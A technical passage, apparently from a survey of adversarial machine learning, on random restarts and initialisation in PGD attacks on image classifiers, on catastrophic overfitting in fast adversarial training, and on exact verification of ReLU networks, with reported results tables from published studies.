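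*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports much larger effects. It tests several defences that need little computation and that another group had proposed as alternatives to adversarial training. Logit squeezing adds noise to the training images and penalises large logits. Clean logit pairing also regularises the logits without using adversarial examples. Adversarial logit pairing does use them, and encourages the network to produce similar logits for an image and its altered version.

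The MNIST tests used 1,000 images and a budget of 0.3. The standard attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The attack chosen after a grid search over the settings took 200 steps of about 0.2, and was then repeated from 10,000 random starts.

| MNIST network | Standard steps, 1 run | Better steps, 1 run | Better steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
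| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For logit squeezing, better steps lowered accuracy by 31.6 points and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The same changes lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 2.5 and 4.7 points. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the networks with logit regularisation often had many local maxima, where a search can get stuck. A step of 0.2 is two thirds of the budget, long enough to jump over small peaks, which probably explains why the larger steps lowered accuracy so much.

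They also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images for the network trained with clean logit pairing. With ten classes, any loss above ln 10 (2.30) means the network mislabels the image. On some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above this threshold. These images have a small $p$, and an evaluation with 20 restarts would usually count them as robust. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that the final losses on their networks stayed close together even over 100,000 starts.

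Restarts also reversed the ranking of two defenses. Adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy by 1.4 percentage points under the standard attack and 1.1 under the stronger one. After 10,000 runs, the apparent benefit was gone, and accuracy was 2.3 points lower with the pairing than without it. That difference is only 23 of the 1,000 test images, so it doesn't prove that the pairing did harm.

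Ten thousand runs of 200 steps take up to two million gradient computations for each image that survives, 50,000 times as many as the standard attack uses.

Restarts mattered less in the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, at a budget of 16/255. The logit-squeezed network's accuracy under attack fell from 27.0% to 7.0% with better steps, and then to 1.7% with 100 runs. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 16.0% to 7.6% and then to 6.7% with the same changes. Logit squeezing looked 11 points better than adversarial training under the standard attack, but better steps alone removed that lead.

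On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy under attack of a released network trained with adversarial logit pairing fell from 31.8% to 10.0% with better steps and to 3.6% with 100 runs. These attacks were targeted, so untargeted ones would probably have lowered accuracy further.

### When more steps help more than restarts

A curve of accuracy against restarts can be misleading when it is flat. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and found that nine runs reduced its accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.86%, with more than half of that drop coming from the second run. They took this, along with plots of a smooth-looking loss surface, as evidence that the network wasn't just making the search harder.

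With the logit margin as the loss, longer runs lowered accuracy from 49.73% after 20 steps to 42.36% after 100 and 40.94% after 1,000. The 100-step attack used fewer gradients than nine runs of 20 steps and left accuracy 7.5 points lower, though the restart test used cross-entropy, which may explain part of the gap. Under 20-step attacks, the logit-squeezed network had looked more robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that it was less robust under such long attacks. The 20-step runs had apparently stopped too early from every start, so more restarts couldn't fix the problem.

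Huang and colleagues kept the number of restarts at five for each of two step sizes and increased only the number of steps. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its originally correct labels after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200. The same increase lowered the figure for another, DINO ViT-S/16, by only 2.0 points. These tests used an l2 budget and ordinary pretrained networks. Across all 42 networks, the longer attack took 41.03 GPU-hours, about 19 times the 2.15 needed for the shorter one.

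It makes sense to lengthen a single run until accuracy stops falling, then use the remaining compute for restarts. Even then, a flat accuracy curve shows only that this search has stopped finding errors.

### Starts that vary the model's outputs

Uniform starts are spread widely in pixel space, but a network may respond to all of them in nearly the same way. Random noise changes the loss far less than sign steps of the same size, and it has little effect on the logits either. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, therefore choose starts that produce different outputs. For each restart, their method works as follows:

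1. Draw a uniform point of the attack set.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. Together these weights form a vector $w$.
3. Take two sign steps of size ε that increase $w^\top z(x)$, the weighted sum of the logits, and clip after each.
4. Run ordinary PGD from the resulting point.

One draw of the weights might raise the logits for ship and frog and lower the one for cat, while the next changes the logits differently. The weights don't depend on the correct label, so the starting point isn't necessarily closer to an error. Two steps of size ε are enough to cross the cube. When Tashiro and colleagues tested other settings, they tried only those that satisfied the same 2ε condition, and the choice among them changed the average accuracy by at most 0.05 points.

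For ten starts on each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average distance between logits was 0.38 with uniform starts and 6.41 with the new starts, which use random weights. Starts produced by two PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the increase comes from the random weights.

Each extra step takes about as much computation as a PGD step, so a fair comparison has to remove two steps from the main search. With 20 steps and 20 runs in total, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group was 46.06% under uniform starts and 44.45% under output-diversified starts. Output-diversified starts lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on an ImageNet network (43.5% to 42.3%) and by only 0.1 on MNIST (90.31% to 90.21%). Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the simpler MNIST network is closer to linear, so varying the pixels already gives fairly varied outputs.

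Stronger attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network show how much compute this can save:

| Attack | Steps × runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, uniform starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.06% |
| PGD, output-diversified starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.03% |
| Tuned PGD, output-diversified starts | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |

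MultiTargeted also varies its runs, by aiming at different wrong classes on different restarts. An attack with diversified starts matched its results using a sixtieth as many gradient computations. The tuned version of that attack also shrank its step size during the run, so the starts don't account for all of the improvement.

The results on six other CIFAR-10 defences varied more. Going from one uniform run to 20 lowered accuracy by between 0.4 and 3.2 points, with a median of about 0.7. Replacing the uniform starts with diversified ones, without extra computation, lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points, with a median of 2.2. One defence fell from 59.69% after one run to 56.49% after 20 uniform runs and 39.52% after 20 diversified ones, dropping from third of the six to last.

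The advantage of diversified starts over uniform ones depends on having several runs. With a single run, they were sometimes worse, because a random direction in output space can lead the search to a poor local maximum. With enough draws, at least one direction is usually useful.

### Work on initialisation since 2025

Some recent gains come from shortening each run. The cycle detection of Doldo and colleagues cut the number of steps about tenfold on several ImageNet networks. If runs from random starts cycle as quickly as their runs from the original image, the same compute would allow about ten restarts instead of one. For an image with $p$ = 0.05, that would raise the chance of success from 5% to about 40%.

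Much of the other work concerns attackers who see only the predicted label. These attackers can't use the gradient to correct a poor start, so the starting direction matters more. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) shows that a random direction has zero expected agreement with the sign of the gradient, since each entry is as likely to be wrong as right. Its attack starts from patterns concentrated in particular spatial frequencies, and it succeeded much less often with other starts. The paper also tries more than one pattern, because no single pattern works best against every defence.

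*GuidedRay* (2026) deals with targeted attacks in the same setting. It derives several starting directions from images of the target class. These directions were more diverse than those in RayS, an earlier attack, and the search for a first adversarial direction succeeded more often and with fewer queries. This agrees with Tashiro and colleagues' argument for diversity, although some of the gain may come from the better quality of the directions.

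*PrivMark* (2026) found a benefit from starting points that barely differ between images. It alters images so that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, do not reveal private information in them. A neural network generates a starting perturbation for each image, and the attack then refines it. Starting from no perturbation instead, with the same compute, lowered the two main success measures by 4 to 8 percentage points. About 93.6% of the generated perturbations' energy (their squared size) lay along one direction shared by all the images. The paper therefore recommends a single shared perturbation as the default start, but it has not yet compared this with the full generator at equal compute.

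## Random starts in single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of training images, so the amount of computation it needs depends mostly on how many gradient steps the attack takes. FGSM takes only one, but networks trained on FGSM images can lose all their robustness to attacks with more steps. A random start often prevents this, though researchers still disagree about why.

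### The training loop

For each batch of images, adversarial training does the following:

1. Hold the current weights fixed and attack every image in the batch.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original correct labels.
3. Update the weights to lower that loss, and move on to the next batch.

The attack has to run again after each weight update because images that fooled the model before the update may not fool it afterward. Each update takes eight forward and backward passes with seven-step PGD, but only two with FGSM. "Free" adversarial training needs only one, because it uses the same backward pass to change the image and the weights. It repeats each batch several times and carries the change to the images over from one repeat to the next and from one batch to the next.

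Wong, Rice and Kolter, in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that this carry-over explained why free training worked and FGSM training did not. A change made for the previous batch has little to do with the new images, so its main effect might be to start the attack away from the original image. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, starting FGSM from a uniform random point and clipping the result to the budget. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, using 50 steps and ten restarts.

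| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Change from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The random step of Tramèr and colleagues, which moves every value by half the budget, was much less reliable in training than a uniform start with a full-size gradient step. On MNIST, it gave an average robust accuracy of 34.58% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The uniform start gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

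Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start was as effective as PGD training. Their best single-step result is comparable to the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training on a different network. But when Wong and colleagues used the same modern learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic for seven-step PGD training, it reached 50.69%, 4.6 points above their best single-step result.

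These general techniques also account for most of the speed-up. On the same hardware, the original PGD training code would have needed about 83 hours. With the new techniques, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes, and single-step training did so in 6 minutes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues gave the failures in the table a name, catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. (Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robustness on test images slowly declines while robustness on training images keeps improving.)

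Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced one such collapse in a ResNet-18 that they trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. Until about epoch 23, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then, within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

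An accuracy of 86.7% against FGSM is about what such a network gets on unaltered images, so the training attack had stopped lowering its accuracy. From then on, the network was in effect training on clean images.

The fall is even quicker than these figures show. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a similar network every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A weak PGD attack would not have revealed the collapse, since accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%.

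The simplest remedy is early stopping. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack dropped. This kept the network trained with the zero start from losing its robustness, and it reached 38.86% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended so early.

### More varied examples or shorter ones

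Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. With plain FGSM, the network trains only on corners of the box and may become robust only there. As evidence, they found that PGD attacks on a collapsed network left many values between the original and the limit, while on a healthy network most values ended up near the limit.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether robustness requires training on points from the interior of the l-infinity box. They modified PGD training by moving the result of each ten-step attack to a corner of the box, so the network trained only on corners. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, averaged over five runs each. Interior points are therefore not necessary for robustness. They could still help when the attack has only one step, since a ten-step attack finds good corners anyway.

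Their own explanation was that a random start makes the change to the image shorter. If a pixel value's slope is positive at every starting point, a step of 1.25ε (10/255 at the usual budget) takes the value to its upper limit from 62.5% of starting points. From the rest, it ends up between 0.25ε and ε above its original value. Plain FGSM would always have moved it by the full ε.

For any step size α from 0 to 2ε, their lemma bounds the expected l2 length of the change δ in an image with $d$ values:

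$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

At α = 1.25ε, the terms under the second root are −0.326ε², 0.781ε² and 0.333ε², and they sum to 0.789ε². The length is at most about 0.89ε√d, and this bound is close to exact for images with thousands of values. Plain FGSM gives a length of ε√d. The formula gives the same length at α = 2ε, because every value then reaches its limit wherever it starts. This equal length fits the collapse at 16/255 in the table above, although the collapse would also follow from the diversity explanation.

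The length of the change matters because FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss, and the approximation's error grows roughly with the square of that length. A change of length 0.89ε√d has a squared length 21% smaller than that of plain FGSM.

If this is the whole benefit, FGSM with a shorter step and no randomness should do just as well. At a budget of 8/255, 0.89ε is about 7/255, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with that step from the original image:

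| Training attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 36.35% |
| FGSM | 7/255 | 45.35% |
| FGSM with a random start | 10/255 | 45.60% |

The shorter step did as well as the random start, within the variation between runs. All three figures come from runs with early stopping, so they measure the best network from each run, not how often each method collapses.

They found no benefit from random starts in PGD training either. With two steps of ε/2, starting the attack at the original image gave 48.43% robust accuracy, and starting it at a random point gave 45.06%. Two steps of this size can move each pixel by at most ε, which is half the distance the attack may need to cover from a random start. Doubling the step size raised the robust accuracy with a random start to 48.07%.

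### Recovery after a collapse

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, tested a network every ten batches and found that even a successful run with random starts collapsed, then recovered within a few batches. Tests at the end of each epoch could not show this. They argued that random starts work because they make it possible to find a useful attack direction again after the gradient at the original image becomes misleading.

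To check this, they trained with plain FGSM and no random start, but switched to ten-step PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped sharply. The network collapsed repeatedly, recovered each time and ended up robust. Random starts are therefore unnecessary if something else restores robustness after a collapse, but this isn't direct evidence that random starts restore it themselves. Adding random starts to this scheme also made collapses much rarer, so they must also help prevent collapses.

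Random starts don't prevent collapse indefinitely. Li and colleagues began 25 runs of 100 epochs with random starts and a standard stepwise learning-rate schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. With the PGD repairs, training could continue, and robust accuracy rose from 46.14% to 48.43%. Full PGD training reached 51.74% but took almost six times as long as training with the repairs.

### Gradient alignment

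FGSM is exact if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point of the l-infinity ball:

$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x + \eta)\big)\Big], \quad \eta_i \text{ uniform between } -\varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

The alignment between the two gradients is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the gradients are almost perpendicular. In the collapse at epoch 23, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Newly initialised networks have high alignment (0.85 for the ResNet-18), which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

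The researchers also produced a collapse in a shallow network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, that was small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so even a tiny random change to the image changed which units were active and therefore the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the problem to particular filters.

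Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,(1 - \text{alignment})$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which depends on the directions of the gradients but not their size. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as FGSM training.

At larger budgets the difference between GradAlign and a random start is dramatic. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. A random start with a step of 1.25ε extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. These are the results without early stopping:

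| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Two-step PGD training also collapsed in some runs at 16/255. GradAlign prevented collapse even at 32/255, a budget so large that clean accuracy fell to 23%.

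### Noise larger than the budget

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got similar protection without the extra gradient computation. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each value, takes one sign step of size ε from there and doesn't clip the result to the budget. A training image can therefore differ from the original by up to 3ε in any value, well outside the attack set. They treat the noise as data augmentation (random variation of the training images), not as part of the attack.

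Stronger noise and the removal of clipping both matter. Clipping after strong noise removes much of the gradient step, so the perturbation is closer to pure noise. Without clipping, noise within the budget did not always prevent collapse. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with about a third of the compute. It needed some tuning at large perturbation budgets, and ten-step PGD training still did better, by a margin that grew with the budget.

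These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter changes prevent collapse. If the noise doesn't affect the signs of the gradient, the average squared change to a value is 4ε²/3 from the noise plus ε² from the step. The whole change is then about 1.53ε√d long, 72% longer than with an ordinary random start and a step of 1.25ε. Even measured from the noisy point, where the attack computes its gradient, the change is no shorter than in plain FGSM, because the step is ε√d long in both. Shortening the change may be one way to avoid collapse, but it can't be the only one.

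de Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around images stayed smooth after N-FGSM training, much as it does with GradAlign. They suggest that strong noise has the same effect as an explicit smoothness penalty.

### Methods since 2025

Comparing all these remedies is difficult because their inventors used different networks and schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained about twenty methods under one protocol, with three runs each. Here are some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 under AutoAttack:

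| Training method | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 0.30 | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 5.33 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.41 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 0.62 | 94 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 0.15 | 43 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 0.15 | 117 min |

Plain FGSM doesn't score zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. Even with this selection, results with a random start varied by several points between runs. LIET, a 2025 method, removes information about the correct label during training. This fits Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's label-leaking hypothesis that networks can infer the label from the pattern of FGSM changes.

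Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Many of them do match or surpass PGD training without weight averaging, which scored 44.33%, but the single-step methods all used weight averaging. Compared with PGD training that also used it, LIET was 0.50 points behind on CIFAR-10, 0.26 behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.11 ahead on Tiny ImageNet. The remaining gap is small, and PGD training takes more than twice as much compute.

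*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a few "abnormal" training examples, on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, appear before a collapse. Its remedy penalises changes in such examples and adds almost no computation. The method may be unreliable on harder datasets. In the results that Pan reproduces from the benchmark, a version of it averaged 8.74% on Tiny ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.65, so at least one run must have failed badly.

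Catastrophic overfitting can be prevented without random noise. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) does so at 8/255 by adjusting the norm that defines the single step, and its training takes only 2% longer than FGSM training. But its best AutoAttack result, 49.62%, comes from a version that adds a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs. *SORA* (2026) groups earlier remedies by strategy and puts added noise and adaptive step sizes in separate families.

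### Weight drift and the dispute over causes

Most of these methods change the attack or the loss. Pan instead compared the current weights with a running average that moves 0.05% of the way towards them after every update. When the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD.

Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their average to their current values. After a collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% along this path, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift out of the robust region even though the training loss is no better outside it.

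This is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced, where accuracy under the training attack doubled. Such a rise would normally come with a large fall in the training loss. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident, may explain part of the difference. Pan used strong label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even on correctly classified images and so makes relative changes in the loss smaller.

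Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. The underlying single-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. However, only one of these four runs triggered the reset. That run finished at 50.61%, but with a 10-point threshold it reset one epoch later and finished at 7.94%. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too.

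Researchers broadly agree that after collapse, a single gradient step no longer finds a good adversarial example, but they disagree about the cause. In Pan's runs, the directions of the training attack and PGD began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. GradAlign's success suggests that this misalignment is also necessary for collapse. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented collapse at 8/255 almost as well by penalising large gradients, so it is unclear what exactly a remedy has to control.

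Even the basic effect of a random start isn't settled on larger images. Two groups trained ImageNet networks at 6/255 and got opposite results:

| Training attack | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | de Jorge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.6% | 0.08% |
| FGSM with a random start | 0.1% | 16.49% |

The random start prevented a collapse in one experiment, but in the other only the network with the random start collapsed. Neither group reports how much its results varied over repeated runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that repeating their experiment with several random seeds would have taken too much computation.

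## How close projected gradient descent comes to the worst perturbation

For most networks, nobody can compute the highest loss in the attack set. Researchers therefore judge how close projected gradient descent (PGD) comes to it by checking how consistently PGD reaches the same loss from different random starts, comparing it with exact answers on a few small networks, and measuring how much newer attacks improve on it.

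### The first-order conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly higher losses than PGD does. They call such an attacker a first-order adversary because the gradient is a first derivative. If they are right, a network that resists PGD resists every attack of this kind.

They compare this first-order limit to the one in cryptography, where a scheme only has to withstand attackers who can run polynomial-time computations. Most optimisation in machine learning uses gradient methods, so limiting attackers to gradients seemed natural. The comparison is fairly loose, though, because cryptographers limit how much an attacker can compute by any method, whereas the first-order limit excludes methods that need little computation and that a real attacker is free to use.

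The main evidence in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" comes from five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. PGD ran from 100,000 random points in each image's box until the loss levelled off, on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers.

The runs reached different maxima, which makes their similar losses much better evidence than 100,000 visits to one peak would be. The distances between the end points were close to the expected distance between two random points of the box, which is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d/3}$, or 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. The changes to the image were also nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

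Finding no outlier in 100,000 runs rules out, at the 95% level, only higher maxima that a run reaches with a probability above about 0.003%. A run may reach a maximum less often than that if reaching it depends on the starting values of many pixels. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist, but claim that gradient methods would struggle to find them.

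They also point out that networks trained against PGD resist a wide range of other attacks. This supports the conjecture only to the extent that the other attacks differ from PGD, and many of them follow the same gradients. Later tests mostly found that PGD is most reliable on these networks. One might expect the opposite because training against PGD has a selection effect. It removes the adversarial examples that PGD can find and does not directly target the rest.

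### Exact answers on small networks

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) translates the network, the image and the budget into one system of equations and inequalities. A solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

Most of the translation is easy. The box becomes a pair of inequalities for each pixel value, and each linear layer becomes a set of linear equations. The difficulty is the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph has a kink, so linear conditions alone can't describe it exactly.

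Suppose a ReLU receives $v$ and outputs $h = \max(0, v)$, and that $v$ stays between $l$ and $u$ for every image in the box. If $l$ is at least 0, then $h = v$ throughout. If $u$ is at most 0, then $h = 0$ throughout. If $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the translation needs a switch $s$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le u\,s, \qquad h \le v - l(1 - s)$$

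With $s = 0$, the condition $h \le u\,s$ forces $h$ to 0. With $s = 1$, the last condition becomes $h \le v$, which together with $h \ge v$ gives $h = v$. A problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program, and general-purpose solvers exist for such programs.

The earlier two-pixel PGD example shows how the bounds save work. There $a$ can range from 0.40 to 0.60 and $b$ from 0 to 0.12. A ReLU that receives $a + b - 0.1$ always gets at least 0.30, so it is always active. One that receives $b - a$ gets at most −0.28, so it always outputs 0. One that receives $a - 2b - 0.2$ gets anything from −0.04 to 0.40, so it needs a switch. This method, interval arithmetic, gives exact bounds for the first layer but looser ones in deeper layers, because it ignores that all the neurons depend on the same pixels. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use a slower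 method with tighter bounds for the ReLUs that interval arithmetic doesn't show to be always active or always 0.

The solver tries both settings of a switch and abandons a branch once it has no solution even with fractional values allowed for the remaining switches. Its running time depends much more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network. It averaged 3.5 seconds per image on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, which had 121 unstable ReLUs for a typical image, and 136 seconds on one trained against PGD, which had 546. Both networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs.

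For five MNIST networks, the solver settled every test image. The last column is the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, not counting images that the network mislabels without any attack:

| Network | Budget ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained for proofs | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Small, trained against PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
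| Small, trained for proofs | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Small, trained for proofs | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Small, trained for proofs | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, the error under PGD was within a percentage point of the exact error. At 0.4, PGD failed to find adversarial examples that exist for almost a tenth of the test set. On CIFAR-10, the solver ran out of time on a few images, so the true error is known only to within narrow bounds. At 2/255, the error was 48.23% under PGD, and the true error was between 49.84% and 50.20%. For a larger network at 8/255, the error was 76.52% under PGD, and the true error was between 77.29% and 77.60%.

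PGD was far more likely to find no adversarial example for an image if the nearest one lay close to the limit ε. Adversarial examples then probably fill only a tiny part of the box. An evaluation that misses only these images overstates robust accuracy at ε but would be about right for a slightly smaller budget, so the error seems fairly benign to me.

However, these networks are unusual because they are small and most of them were trained to make proofs succeed at the expense of much of their clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, for example, mislabelled 72.93% of unaltered images. Croce and Hein also tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at 0.3. Their best PGD variant reduced its accuracy to 94.77%, and a combination of several attacks reduced it to 93.96%. PGD therefore overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at most 1.45 percentage points,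 and the combination by at most 0.64.

### Why exact search is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues, who built an earlier exact verifier called Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A small construction shows why verification is hard by turning the logic problem 3-SAT into a search for an adversarial example.

3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies $m$ conditions, each of a form like "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". Take an image with $n$ values, all equal to 0.5, and a budget of 0.5. Each value can then range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For each variable, one ReLU is enough to compute the distance to the nearer end of the range:

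$$t_i = x_i - \max(0,\; 2x_i - 1)$$

For each condition, another ReLU measures how nearly the image satisfies it. For the condition above,

$$c_j = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big),$$

which is the sum of the three terms $x_1$, $1 - x_2$ and $x_3$, capped at 1. Let the wrong class have the logit $\sum_j c_j - \sum_i t_i$ and the correct class the constant logit $m - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

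If some choice satisfies every condition, the matching corner of the box has every $c_j$ equal to 1 and every $t_i$ equal to 0, so the wrong logit is $m$ and the network makes an error. If no choice does, then rounding any point of the box to the nearest corner gives a corner where at least one condition fails. Each of that condition's three terms rounded down to 0. Before rounding, each term was equal to the $t_i$ of its variable, so the condition's $c_j$ is at most $\sum_i t_i$. The other conditions add at most $m - 1$, so the wrong logit is at most $m - 1$ and the network is correct everywhere in the box.

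A fast exact method for all ReLU networks, or even just those with a single hidden layer, would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does. PGD would do so too if a modest number of steps always found an adversarial example where one exists. But this is a worst-case result. Trained networks don't usually encode 3-SAT problems, and a verifier can still succeed on many of these networks.

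### Verification in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, usually encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and combines these lines, layer by layer, into bounds on the logits, instead of handing the whole network to a general solver. If the bounds are too loose to settle an image, the tool splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases and bounds each separately. It also tightens the bounds by gradient ascent, and all of this runs efficiently on graphics processors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines similar techniques, and its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

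The benchmark networks still fall far short of the best image classifiers. The competition's two CIFAR-10 vision transformers have two or three layers, around 70,000 parameters and clean accuracies of about 60%, and the budget is only 1/255. Their benchmark excludes images that simple bounds proved robust and images for which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example, leaving those that are hard to settle either way. Each tool had 100 seconds per image. The competition also includes VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values.

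Even an exact answer may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Many verifiers model the network in real arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every operation, so different software can give different labels to an image very close to the decision boundary. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if a reference run of the network confirms it with no tolerance.

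### Masked and vanishing gradients

PGD fails worst under gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that gradient masking had made many defences look robust, and they broke most of the ones they examined.

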